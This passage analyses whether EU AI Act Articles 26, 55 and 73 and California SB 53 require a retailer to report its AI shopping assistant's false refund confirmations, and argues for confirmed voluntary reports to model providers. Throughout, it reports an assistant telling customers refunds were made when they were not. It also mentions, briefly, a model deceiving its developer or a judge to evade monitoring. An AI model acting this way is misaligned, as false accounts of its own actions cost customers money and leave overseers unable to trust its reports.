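The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed many of the high-risk rules, including the deployer duties in Article 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of certain regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

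The status of Article 73, which requires suppliers to report serious incidents, is less clear. It is outside the postponed sections, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus didn't change the Act's general start date. The article would therefore formally have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't yet apply, so probably few suppliers have to report anything under it before December 2027.

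#### Would the false refund count?

The retailer's assistant probably isn't high-risk, because answering questions about orders and refunds is not one of the Act's listed high-risk uses. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of such uses. In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. According to Mondaq's *Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a system whose intended purpose matches none of the listed uses can't be high-risk under that list.

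Even in a high-risk system, a missing $40 would be unlikely to qualify as a serious incident. The European Commission's *Article 3* limits the term to incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- Death or serious harm to health.
- Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- A breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.
- Serious harm to property or the environment.

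The slight bias against non-native speakers of English might come closer to being reportable if it amounted to unlawful discrimination. But the assistant would still not be high-risk, so these articles would not require the retailer to report it.

The Act also has a category for harm to many people, called a "widespread infringement". This can be the same unlawful practice, by one company, that harms people's collective interests in at least three EU countries at the same time. False refund messages might qualify if the retailer operated in three EU countries and the messages broke EU consumer law. However, Article 73 mentions widespread infringements only when it sets a two-day deadline for reports, and the whole article concerns high-risk systems.

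The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of potentially harmful patterns as the first objective of the reporting rules. But a pattern made up of thousands of small losses might never produce one incident serious enough to report, so the rules could miss it. The Commission released the guidance with a reporting template (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

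If the retailer also used an AI system to decide which customers could pay in installments, that system would be high-risk because it assesses people's credit. From December 2027, the retailer could have to keep the system's logs for six months, so deleting them after 14 days would break the rule. But Article 26 doesn't list what the logs must contain, so they could still lack the tool results.

A separate rule covers companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires these companies to track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The retailer's false refund messages would almost certainly not count as a serious incident under this rule either.

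### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 53 applies to frontier developers, so it gives the retailer no duty to report. Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

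- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk results in harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

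A false refund message doesn't fit any of these. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The retailer's 200 missing refunds a week, at $40 each, add up to $8,000. The fourth kind covers deception of the developer, so a model that deceived a customer or the retailer's own judge wouldn't qualify.

Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially through the state's portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to. The retailer could voluntarily report anything it saw that might qualify. The law requires the reporting form to include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

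Reports are exempt from California's public records law, so other deployers won't normally see them. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, notes that the state will publish anonymized, combined information once a year from 2027. This may help policymakers see trends, but a deployer that relied on it could learn about a fault after moving to another model.

| Rule | Who has to report | Does it cover the false refund? |
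| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | No, the assistant isn't high-risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | No, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable models | Almost certainly not, the harm is too small |
| California Senate Bill 53 | Frontier developers | No, it isn't a critical safety incident |

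None of these rules would therefore require the retailer to report the false refund messages, even if it had sent thousands. It would still owe the customers their money and should tell them about the mistake.

### Whether firms should report more

The best argument for wider reporting is that small harms add up across firms. If 200 firms each sent 200 false refund messages a week about $40 orders, customers would be waiting for another $1.6 million in refunds every week, though no single case would be serious enough for the rules above. Sharing can also prevent repeated work. If each firm needed ten hours to trace the same fault to a new version of a model, the work would take 2,000 hours in total, and an early report from one firm could save most of that.

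The most practical objection is noise. If all 200 firms forwarded every flag, and their judges performed like the retailer's, the recipient would get about 400,000 flags a week. Roughly 190,000 would be false alarms. Only about four would concern the mistake that occurs once in a million conversations, and nobody would be likely to find them. Firms should therefore confirm a failure first, for example with the payment ledger, and send one report for each kind of failure with a count of cases.

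This would also keep the work manageable. The retailer has about 4,800 failures a week, too many to report separately. Reporting one new kind of failure a month might take an engineer a day, mostly spent on replays that the retailer needs anyway to test its fix.

Liability is harder to deal with. A written report shows that the firm knew about a problem, and a customer's lawyer could use it in court. Regulators can partly ease this fear. According to act legal, the Commission's reporting template for the most capable models states that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. California exempts reports from public records requests, although officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. Neither protection would cover an email from the retailer to its model provider, so the retailer might want a confidentiality agreement first.

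Invented conversations and totals protect customers' confidentiality, but they can leave out the detail that caused the failure. Suppose the refund tool returns a garbled result whenever a customer's surname contains an apostrophe, and the model treats that result as a success. If the retailer replaced every name with "Customer", neither it nor the provider could reproduce the fault. The retailer should check that its invented version still triggers the failure before sending it.

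Public reporting could also penalize firms that detect more of their failures. If two firms had equally good assistants, but one had a judge with a recall of 90% and the other a judge with a recall of 22%, the first would find about four times as many failures. A ranking based on reported failures would make it look much worse, giving its managers a reason to use a weaker judge. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants raised this general problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measurement tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to control it. Reports should therefore include how many conversations the firm checked and how well its checks work, and regulators should be careful about using the totals to rank firms.

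The burden of a legal duty to report every false statement by a shopping assistant would probably outweigh the benefit. The case for voluntary reports to model providers is much stronger, because the retailer can describe a fault it has confirmed and reproduced without revealing any customer's data. Providers could encourage these reports by giving business customers a dedicated contact for problems with a model's behavior, acknowledging each report, and telling other deployers when they confirm a fault.
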